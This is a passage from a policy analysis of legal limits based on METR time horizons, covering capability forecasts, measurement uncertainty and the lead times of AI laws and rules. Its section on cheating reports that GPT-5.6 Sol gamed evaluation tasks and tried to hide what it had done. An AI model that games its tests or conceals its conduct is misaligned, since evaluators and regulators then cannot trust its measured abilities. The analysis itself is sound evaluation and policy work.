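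Part of the difference may come from timing. METR's horizons cover public models, while its assessment of Anthropic also covers unreleased ones. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. If he is right, the speed-up will appear in the public horizons as companies release those models. dprkay's reanalysis found that a jump was plausible but that growth still had to be faster after it, so the disagreement is mostly about the size of the speed-up.

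### Will the speed-up compound?

The table assumes one step up to a faster, constant pace. Many forecasters expect the pace to keep rising, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Growth could also accelerate without automated research. An agent that can keep a two-week project on course may already have most of the skills a two-month project needs, so later doublings of the horizon could take less improvement than earlier ones. METR's tasks are not yet long enough to test this well.

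The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

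The project attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress to AI, based on METR's estimates that progress has doubled in speed and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. That puts progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives a date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The project's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure.

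The February date deserves the least weight. Before METR's report, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, and Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about why. Selecting the few runs that match a surprising result does not fix the model that gave it such low odds. The simpler methods give dates spread over about a year, and they share much of their evidence, since several rely on Anthropic's data and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. The dates are not forecasts of time horizons, but a system that replaces a company's whole research staff would have to handle projects that take people months, so they fit better with a workyear crossing in 2027 than in 2028.

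One objection to compounding is that ideas get harder to find. Cotra works out how much help researchers must already be getting for overall progress to double in speed. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if only algorithms speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast. She uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.

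Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that after several months at the new pace, the required boost to labour is about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. Growth in the human workforce used to make up for ideas getting harder to find, but it continues at roughly its old rate, so the boost from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. If it stopped rising, doublings would take longer again. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, because each improvement in the models increases the boost. The dispute is over whether this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

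Tadepalli examines this question while holding compute and the number of human researchers fixed. In his model, AI progress feeds back into research through capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. A company with very efficient AI still has to wait for people to do the tasks the AI can't do, while a company whose AI can do nearly everything, but inefficiently, has to spread its compute thinly across all the tasks.

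Tadepalli defines a rate of return for each of the two, which is the number of times it doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates on its own only if both returns exceed 1, and the lower one determines the pace. In the long run, as in the q formula, each doubling of the level of technology takes less time than the last if the lower return is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

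He estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based partly on METR's time horizons, and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. A faster-growing horizon would raise the return on capability but do little to settle whether acceleration would sustain itself, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, none accelerated, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

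Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute needed for training and experiments. If experiments are the constraint, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration is lower than 49%. But the model holds compute fixed, while companies are still adding it, so the horizon could keep growing quickly, or even accelerate for a while, without the self-sustaining process he describes.

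The dates also depend on the kind of work a law uses to define its limit. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how far the findings apply to more complex work. If growth sped up only on tasks with clear answers, AI systems would cross limits defined on METR's software tasks sooner. The dates would change much less for limits defined on everyday company work, where OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly.

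## How precisely and how soon could a crossing be established?

Two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a regulator could have shown that the model had probably passed a workday limit, but a developer could have disputed this with METR's own later analyses. Evidence that a model had crossed the workweek limit took longer because METR's earlier task suite could not measure horizons that long. METR published that evidence in November 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

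### Had Claude Opus 4.6 passed the workday limit?

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and METR added it to its dashboard on 20 February. The first estimate of the model's 50% horizon was about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. Two days later, Cotra gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

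The mistake was that METR's software penalized steep curves when fitting h and β to each model's results. It subtracted a term that grew with β² from the measure of fit, which made every curve a little too shallow. If a model succeeds on most of the suite, its curve falls to 50% near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR found that removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

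That correction left Opus 4.6 above eight hours. Some of the other adjustments METR tried in March did not.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Above eight hours? |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, February | about 14.5 h | Yes |
| Corrected estimate, March | 11 h 59 min | Yes |
| Every task above eight hours counted as eight | about 10–11 h | Yes |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h | Yes |
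| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | No |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | No |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | No |

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research problems. On four of them, the success rate rose from between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate and that a few tasks can change a time horizon substantially. A developer contesting a ban could still have reasonably argued for excluding them.

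The nine-hour figure comes from METR rescoring the model's real results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The rescored results are better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell by three hours, because occasional failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and without them it can be steeper. Similarly, improving on hard tasks that a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note. A model's measured horizon could therefore fall back below a legal limit even though the model had improved.

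The capped figure is the best evidence for a crossing. METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, so that overestimated lengths could not inflate the result, and the horizon still came out above eight hours. The interval also supports a crossing. If its lower half follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true horizon was at least eight hours is about 83%. That would meet the civil standard of "more likely than not" but fall well short of the criminal standard. The 83% also doesn't account for errors in the human times, which METR's intervals leave out.

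Legislators could settle the matter in advance by naming the part of the interval that counts, though the choice changes the date considerably:

- If the upper end has to reach eight hours, GPT-5 crossed in August 2025, since METR puts its interval on Time Horizon 1.1 at 2 to 8 hours. On the original suite, the one in use at the time, the first would have been Claude Opus 4.5 in November.
- If the central estimate has to reach eight hours, Opus 4.6 crossed in February 2026.
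- If the lower end has to reach eight hours, Opus 4.6 did not cross, and neither did GPT-5.6 Sol in June, whose lower end was 5 hours.

Running the same tasks more times would not narrow the interval much. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if every run were independent. A seventh attempt at a task usually ends like the previous six. A more precise horizon estimate requires more tasks, particularly long ones.

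### Saturation

The extra long tasks that METR added in January 2026 narrowed the intervals around its time-horizon estimates. For Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. A month later, the upper end for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had before the tasks were added. METR (2026) reported in February that the expanded suite was already nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost every task in it.

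Because the results include so few failures, many curves fit them about equally well but reach 50% success at very different task lengths. On 8 May METR labelled every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

The suite was still useful for law after the label. A result of "at least 16 hours", such as the one for Claude Mythos Preview, is good evidence that a model has passed a workday limit, but it doesn't show whether the model has passed a workweek limit. The replacement suite from Kinniment and colleagues, whose paper's title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", arrived 28 weeks after the label. During those weeks the frontier reached about 40 hours, so no one could have reliably tested a workweek limit on METR's suite when models were crossing it.

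Longer tasks may not solve the problem for a workmonth or workyear limit. Cotra doubts that many tasks of that length exist. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can split a month-long software project fairly well, and a project of several person-years nearly always. She suspects that most large projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. METR's definition of a task excludes bundles of separate short ones, so a workyear task may be hard to find.

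One proposal is to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. A project that takes one person a year might take a team a few weeks, so a statute with a 2,000-hour limit would have to specify which measure it uses.

### The human times behind the longest tasks

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. The older suite had measured times for six of 14 such tasks, so the share fell from 43% to 16% as long tasks began to matter most. For the rest, a researcher estimated the length, sometimes with an expert's help, because either nobody had attempted the task or nobody had succeeded. Tadepalli notes that the RE-Bench tasks have an eight-hour time limit, so even a measured time can partly reflect that limit.

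METR checked the estimates on tasks that also had a measured time, and about 80% were within a factor of 4 of the true length. A task listed at eight hours could therefore take two hours or 32. Single human attempts were only slightly more accurate, at a factor of 3, although averaging several attempts reduces the error.

These errors probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models. When estimates contain random errors, the highest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, so most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks. The noise adjustment in the table is meant to remove this effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to zero noise. METR warned readers not to rely heavily on the result, because adding noise sometimes had no effect on the horizon of Opus 4.6 and sometimes more than doubled it.

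Leaving out failed human attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of only the people who completed a task successfully, so its recorded times are too short. In a re-analysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%. Applying that increase to the noise-adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 gives about 10 to 11 hours, which is above the workday limit again. Multiplying the two corrections is crude, since they come from different statistical models of the same data, but it shows that a developer could cite one bias to argue that a model is under the limit and a regulator could cite the other to argue that it is over.

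A public agency could pay for better measurements for an eight-hour limit. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so timing the 26 unmeasured tasks would take perhaps a thousand hours or more of skilled work. The original study collected 2,529 hours.

Timing people on tasks for a workmonth limit is much more expensive. Four attempts at one 167-hour task take 668 hours, and 30 such tasks would need about 20,000 hours, eight times the whole original effort. For a workyear limit, time is a bigger obstacle than money. One person needs a year to finish a workyear task, and on the fast trend the frontier horizon grows eightfold in that year. An agency would have to start timing people well before any system came near the limit, or accept experts' guesses about how long the tasks take.

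### Cheating on the tests

The treatment of cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20. When METR (2026) counted cheating runs as failures, as is standard, it estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. A workweek limit and a workmonth limit both fall between the two estimates.

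Excluding the disputed runs did not help, because METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to The Decoder, METR does not consider any of the figures a reliable measure of what the model can do, and Sol also tried to hide what it had done.

A similar dispute arose over a workday limit. Citing an observer's account of METR's results, gentic.news reports a time horizon for GPT-5.4 of about 5.7 hours under the standard rule and about 13 hours if cheating counts as success. That is weak sourcing for a figure a court might rely on, but the Sol result makes a gap of that size plausible.

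No known published figure gives the share of successes on long tasks that reviewers later judged illegitimate. The Sol evaluation suggests the share can be large for some models, at least on the tasks that determine the horizon. A regulator would want this number for every model, because a horizon that depends on a handful of long tasks can change if reviewers reclassify a few runs.

Deciding whether a run counts as cheating takes human judgment. Software and staff both flag suspicious runs, and several METR reviewers then examine them and settle the scores. Some cases are clear, but others might be legitimate shortcuts that a human contractor would also take. METR also believes that the tester's prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. A statute would need an appeal procedure for disputed runs, as sports bodies have for doping.

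Counting cheating as failure makes sense if a law aims to measure useful work. It is less clearly right for a law about dangerous autonomy, because a model that gets around the rules of its test may be more worrying than one that does the task honestly. Such a law could treat a high cheating rate as a trigger separate from the time horizon.

Tasks that need judgment avoid hidden tests, but having staff grade the work creates a different problem. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A developer's lawyer could easily dispute a crossing based on a "borderline" rating.

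### How many months an error is worth

If measured horizons are off by a factor of F, the crossing date moves by D × log₂(F) months, where D is the doubling time in months. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the crossing date by about 5 months on the fast trend and 8 months on the slow one.

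| Source of error | Factor | Doublings | Months, fast trend | Months, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March correction, Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 1.28–1.47 | 0.4–0.6 | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| All tasks or private tasks only, Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3 | 5 |
| Systematic error in the human times | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 | 8 |
| From one end of the interval to the other, Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3.6 | 15 | 25 |
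| Treatment of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 24 | 4.6 | 18 | 32 |

Applying the 2.3-fold error to the actual record gives a similar result. If true horizons were 2.3 times the measured ones, GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes would have been a little over eight hours, and the workday crossing would come six months earlier, in August 2025. If measured horizons were instead 2.3 times the true ones, a model would have needed a measured horizon of about 18 hours to cross. Claude Mythos Preview may have reached that in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra clearly did in September.

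It is easier to establish how much the time horizon has grown than how long it is, since the doubling time barely changed in any of ErnestScribbler's variations. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident that the frontier horizon had grown eightfold since some earlier model but quite unsure whether it had reached eight hours. A limit set as a multiple of a reference model's horizon would take advantage of this, but it would depend heavily on how that model was measured. For example, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell sharply when it changed its task suite in January.

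The conversion to months treats each doubling of the horizon as an equal step, but this does not hold between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve fitted by Nguyen and Fithian is flat. Two models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes are therefore much closer in ability than the nearly fourfold gap suggests. Nguyen and Fithian fitted this one flexible curve, which could bend but never fall, to all 26 AI systems and tested it on groups of tasks held back from the fitting. It predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures.

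A limit inside that range would be very hard to enforce, because a tiny difference in test scores could move a model from one side to the other. Some of the new estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's published intervals. The flexible and straight-line versions nearly agree for the strongest models, so this correction gives little help to anyone disputing whether Opus 4.6's horizon had passed a workday.

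Crossings are harder to establish for limits set at 80% success. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months on the fast trend and 23 on the slow one. In METR's March analysis, by contrast, alternative curves lengthened recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. A court has little basis for deciding whether a model has crossed such a limit when careful analysts of the same data disagree about even the direction of the error. METR's January note described the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

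Moss also fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fit the data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. That difference matters more for predicting the next crossing than for proving that one has happened.

### The wait between release and result

A time horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access to the model and choose a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. They then launch six runs on each task in the main set, check whether the model had enough computing budget, and review suspected cheating. The thousand or so runs could finish in about a day, but staff have to restart some when the test software breaks or a task needs fixing.

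The actual wait for a METR result varies a lot. METR added GPT-5 to its dashboard in the week of its release, Opus 4.6 after about two weeks and Opus 4.5 after three and a half. It added Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, on 3 February 2026, about eleven weeks later. GPT-6 Astra took about as long. On the fast trend, the frontier horizon grows by about 55% in eleven weeks, so a regulator who waits for each result will often be judging a model that its developer is about to replace.

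METR does not test every release, so some models may never have a measured time horizon. If an untested model was the first to pass a limit, the record would date the crossing to a later model. A law could fix this by requiring developers to submit every model above some size for testing, though this would create a queue.

Retesting an old model can be impossible. When METR changed task suites in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest ones needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools. A court that asked in 2027 whether a model sold in 2025 had been over the limit might have to rely on stored results from the original runs. METR publishes its raw data, which has let outsiders re-analyse it, but most task texts are private, so the other side in a dispute could not inspect many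 of the tasks.

Models that companies use in-house create the longest delays, because METR doesn't publish a model's time horizon until the model is public. METR can test a model earlier if the developer agrees, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a duty to report internal models, a company could spend months using a model that had passed a limit before anyone outside could establish the crossing. If the company never released the model, the crossing might never appear in the public record.

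## How long does it take to pass a law or change a rule?

Recent laws on advanced AI have taken between one and just over seven years to get from the first published text to the day their duties apply. California's SB 53 took 12 months. New York's RAISE Act will have taken 21 months when it takes effect in January 2027, and the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems built into products will have taken 87 months. A significant US federal rule usually takes two and a half to four years. Governments also have faster routes, but these cover only certain subjects or depend on companies' consent. In November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department put a chip rule into force four days after releasing it.

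Lead time here means the time from the start of drafting a legal text to the day its duties apply. Outsiders can rarely see when drafting began, so the figures here start from the first published version or, for US federal rules, from the agency's estimate of when work started. Most of the figures are therefore too short by an unknown number of months. A law can also enter into force years before its duties apply, and a time-horizon limit would not restrict anyone until then.

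### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations have started in stages since then, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Act took 39 months from its proposal to enter into force. The first bans applied after 45 months, in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models, including those that depend on the compute threshold, applied after 51 months, in August 2025.

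The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The lead times are now 79 and 87 months. Heuking (2026) points out that legislators amended the Act before its central high-risk obligations had applied.

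The amendments took only eight months. They entered into force on 27 July 2026 and were the first formal changes to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Legislators were hurrying to get the postponement in place before the old start date, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, and they finished six days ahead of it. The package mostly eased burdens on companies, although it also added two prohibited practices. An amendment that tightened a limit, or raised one that safety groups wanted to keep, might meet more resistance and take longer.

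### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, the Assembly passed an amended version 59–7 on 12 September, the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day, and the governor signed it on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

A California bill that passes in its first year normally takes twelve months to take effect, because most new statutes start on the following 1 January. An urgency clause lets a bill take effect on signature if two-thirds of each house vote for it. SB 53's final votes met that threshold (29 of 40 senators and 59 of 80 Assembly members), so a similar bill with an urgency clause could have taken effect after nine months.

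SB 53 was also the second attempt. Wiener introduced a more sweeping bill, SB 1047, in February 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*). It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He then convened an expert working group to design a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysis of SB 53, 2025).

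The working group's final report appeared in June 2025. Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to incorporate its findings, turning it into a frontier AI transparency bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The lead time is 6 months from the rewrite, 12 from the introduction of SB 53 and 23 from the introduction of SB 1047. The 6-month figure suits a legislature that already has a bill under way and an agreed report to draw on. A time-horizon limit would start without either, so 23 months is probably the best guide to how long one would take in California.

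One provision of the July version, requiring annual audits by outside firms, would not have applied until 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that month that the delay would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. A time-horizon limit would also depend on outside testers, so it might need a similar delay.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act had broad support but took almost twice as long as SB 53. The New York State Senate dates the bill to 27 March 2025, and the Senate passed it 58–1 on 12 June. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, the legislature did not deliver it to the governor until 9 December, six months later. She signed it on 19 December.

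New York's governor objected that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed it only after the legislature agreed to change it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and she signed the amendment on 27 March. It added the thresholds that determine who the law covers: training compute above 10^26 operations and, for the strictest duties, annual revenue above $500 million (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

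The Act also creates an office that can write detailed regulations, which will have their own lead times. From January 2028, the office must report to the governor and legislature and recommend any updates to the law. If a time-horizon limit followed the same schedule, the first official recommendation to change it would come almost three years after the bill was introduced.

In all three places, legislators settled important numbers or definitions late. EU negotiators added the compute threshold in the final talks of December 2023, 20 months before it applied. New York's thresholds came 12 months before the law applies, and California's rewrite came 6 months before. A legislature that left the number blank until the last stage could base it on much more recent measurements than those available when the bill was introduced.

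### Bills that have not passed

A list of enacted laws makes legislatures look faster than they are because it leaves out bills that stall. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the US House of Representatives in summer 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to publish information about their models, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

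More ambitious federal proposals were still drafts. In June, a Republican and a Democratic member of the House published one that would block state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

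The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, and the bills would have to go through committee again. The drafts make state lead times less certain, because a federal law could cancel a state's time-horizon limit before it applied.

The UK government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill.

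Failed attempts lengthen the average wait. If each attempt takes a year and succeeds with probability p, the average wait from the first attempt is 1/p years. California passed one frontier AI bill in two attempts, so p = 1/2 gives an average wait of two years, close to the actual 23 months. If only one attempt in five succeeds, the average wait is five years. Attempts are not independent, however. SB 53, for example, built on the failure of SB 1047, so the formula probably overstates the wait when a legislature keeps returning to the same subject.

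### Federal rulemaking in the United States

Congress could write a time-horizon limit into a statute or tell an agency to set one. The agency would normally use notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposed rule, considers public comments and publishes a final rule. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes three phases of rulemaking.

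1. **Initiation.** The agency identifies a problem, often because a statute requires a rule or someone petitions for one. Staff gather information and write a concept document, and work formally begins when managers approve it.
2. **Proposed rule.** Staff draft the rule and analyse its effects, including costs and benefits if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) then reviews significant drafts, generally within 90 days, and the agency publishes the proposal.
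3. **Final rule.** The agency answers the comments, revises the text and analyses, sends a significant rule to OIRA again and publishes the final version with an effective date.

OIRA's reviews can change the numbers in a rule. GAO examined 12 rules that were subject to OIRA review, and the reviews led to changes in 10 of them. In one, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut how long dietary supplement makers must keep reserve samples from three years to two.

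GAO also timed 16 rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008. They took just over four years on average from initiation to final publication, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The table lists each agency's average in years.

| Agency | Rules | Initiation to proposed rule | Proposed to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
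| Department of Transportation | 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| FDA | 4 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| All | 16 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The rules took an average of 51 months, and about 60% of that time passed before the public saw a proposal. Measured from the proposed rule, the average is 20 months. Two very slow FDA rules raise the 51-month average, and the median is about 41 months.

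The differences between agencies are hard to interpret because the sample includes only four rules from each. The SEC was the fastest, and as an independent agency it does not send its rules to OIRA. Its four rules also dealt with fairly narrow matters, such as online forums for shareholders. The rule closest to a new-technology case is the Federal Aviation Administration's rule on human space flight, which took 23 months. GAO found that rules on complex or new topics usually take longer, while rules with a statutory deadline may move faster. The sample was random within the chosen agencies, but GAO warns that it does not represent all agencies or all rules.

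A later study by the advocacy group Public Citizen found a shorter average. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years on average, and almost four at the EPA. When an agency asked for comments before drafting a proposal, the average was more than four years. Public Citizen counted from a rule's first listing in the government's regulatory agenda, which may come after the agency has started work, so its figure is not directly comparable with GAO's.

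If Congress left the number to an agency, the time needed for the rule would be added to the time needed for the statute. If the statute took 12 months and the rule then took 30, the limit would apply after three and a half years.

After an agency publishes a rule, opponents can sue. A court can postpone the rule while it hears the case, or strike it down. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a ban on most noncompete clauses in employment contracts in January 2023 and adopted it in April 2024, to take effect that September. Two weeks before the start date, a federal judge in Texas set the ban aside nationwide, and it never took effect. Many rules survive such challenges, but a developer would have plenty to contest in a time-horizon limit, starting with how the time horizon is measured.

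### Delegated acts in the EU

The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, a regulation it makes on its own under powers that Parliament and the Council have granted in a statute. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes its draft for four weeks of public feedback. After it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

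On paper, the procedure therefore takes roughly four to seven months, plus drafting. There is no measured lead time because the threshold is still at its original level. Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the power at any time.

The same route could arguably bring a time horizon into EU law. The factors for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk already include its benchmark results and level of autonomy, and the Commission can update that list by delegated act. A horizon added this way would lead to extra duties for the developer, but a ban would need a new statute.

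### Interim final rules in the United States

An agency can put an interim final rule into effect first and ask for comments afterwards. The general law on rulemaking allows an agency to issue a rule without first publishing a proposal if it has good cause, meaning that advance notice would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The law also exempts rules on military and foreign affairs. GAO studied a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. It estimated that agencies published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of the others.

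Export controls have a statutory exemption of their own, so chip rules can take effect quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the latest chip rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and exporters need one to ship such chips to five more countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

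The four days don't include the time spent preparing the rule. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* calls the rule "long-awaited", and the announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it, so several parts of the government had worked on it before anyone outside it saw the text.

The first chip rules give a better idea of how long it takes to revise a numerical limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued them on 7 October 2022. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers chips designed to fall just below the performance limits, and in October 2023 the bureau replaced parts of the rules with a second interim rule (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Revising the limits took about 12 months, even though the bureau could skip the proposal stage.

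Officials can also quickly suspend a rule they made quickly. The Bureau issued an interim rule on 30 September 2025 that extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, six weeks after the Bureau issued it.

Another interim rule, from January 2025, covered the most advanced AI models as well as chips. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. By then a new administration had taken office and decided not to enforce the rule. In May 2026, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still referred to that policy.

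The agency could probably use this route for a time-horizon limit only if the limit restricted exports, such as those of the trained weights of models above a certain horizon. A limit on what companies may release or develop domestically would need another legal basis, or a statute that required the agency to issue an interim final rule.

### Voluntary commitments

A government can also ask companies to accept a limit. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

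Officials and the companies set some of the accord's deadlines later, on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

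The voluntary accord went from signature to standards in four months, faster than any statute here. But companies can leave it, and none of the milestones announced in December limits what a model can do. Companies might be slower to accept a time-horizon limit that stopped them from selling their best models.

### Lead times from shortest to longest

The months in the table run from the first date in each row to the date the text applies. For the two averages of US rules, they run only to publication of the final rule, so the true lead times are slightly longer.

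| Measure | First text or start | Adopted | In force | Applies | Months | How typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule on remote access | 15 Nov 2026 | 15 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | 0.1 | Common for export controls, but leaves out drafting |
| White House accord | 29 Sept 2026 | 29 Sept 2026 | – | 31 Jan 2027 | 4 | Possible only if companies agree |
| US rule on AI chips and models | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | 15 May 2025 (planned) | 4 | Unusual, because the government chose not to enforce it |
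| EU delegated act on the compute threshold | Draft act | Commission decision | After 3–6 months without objection | Set in the act | 4–7 | Untested for this threshold, and leaves out drafting |
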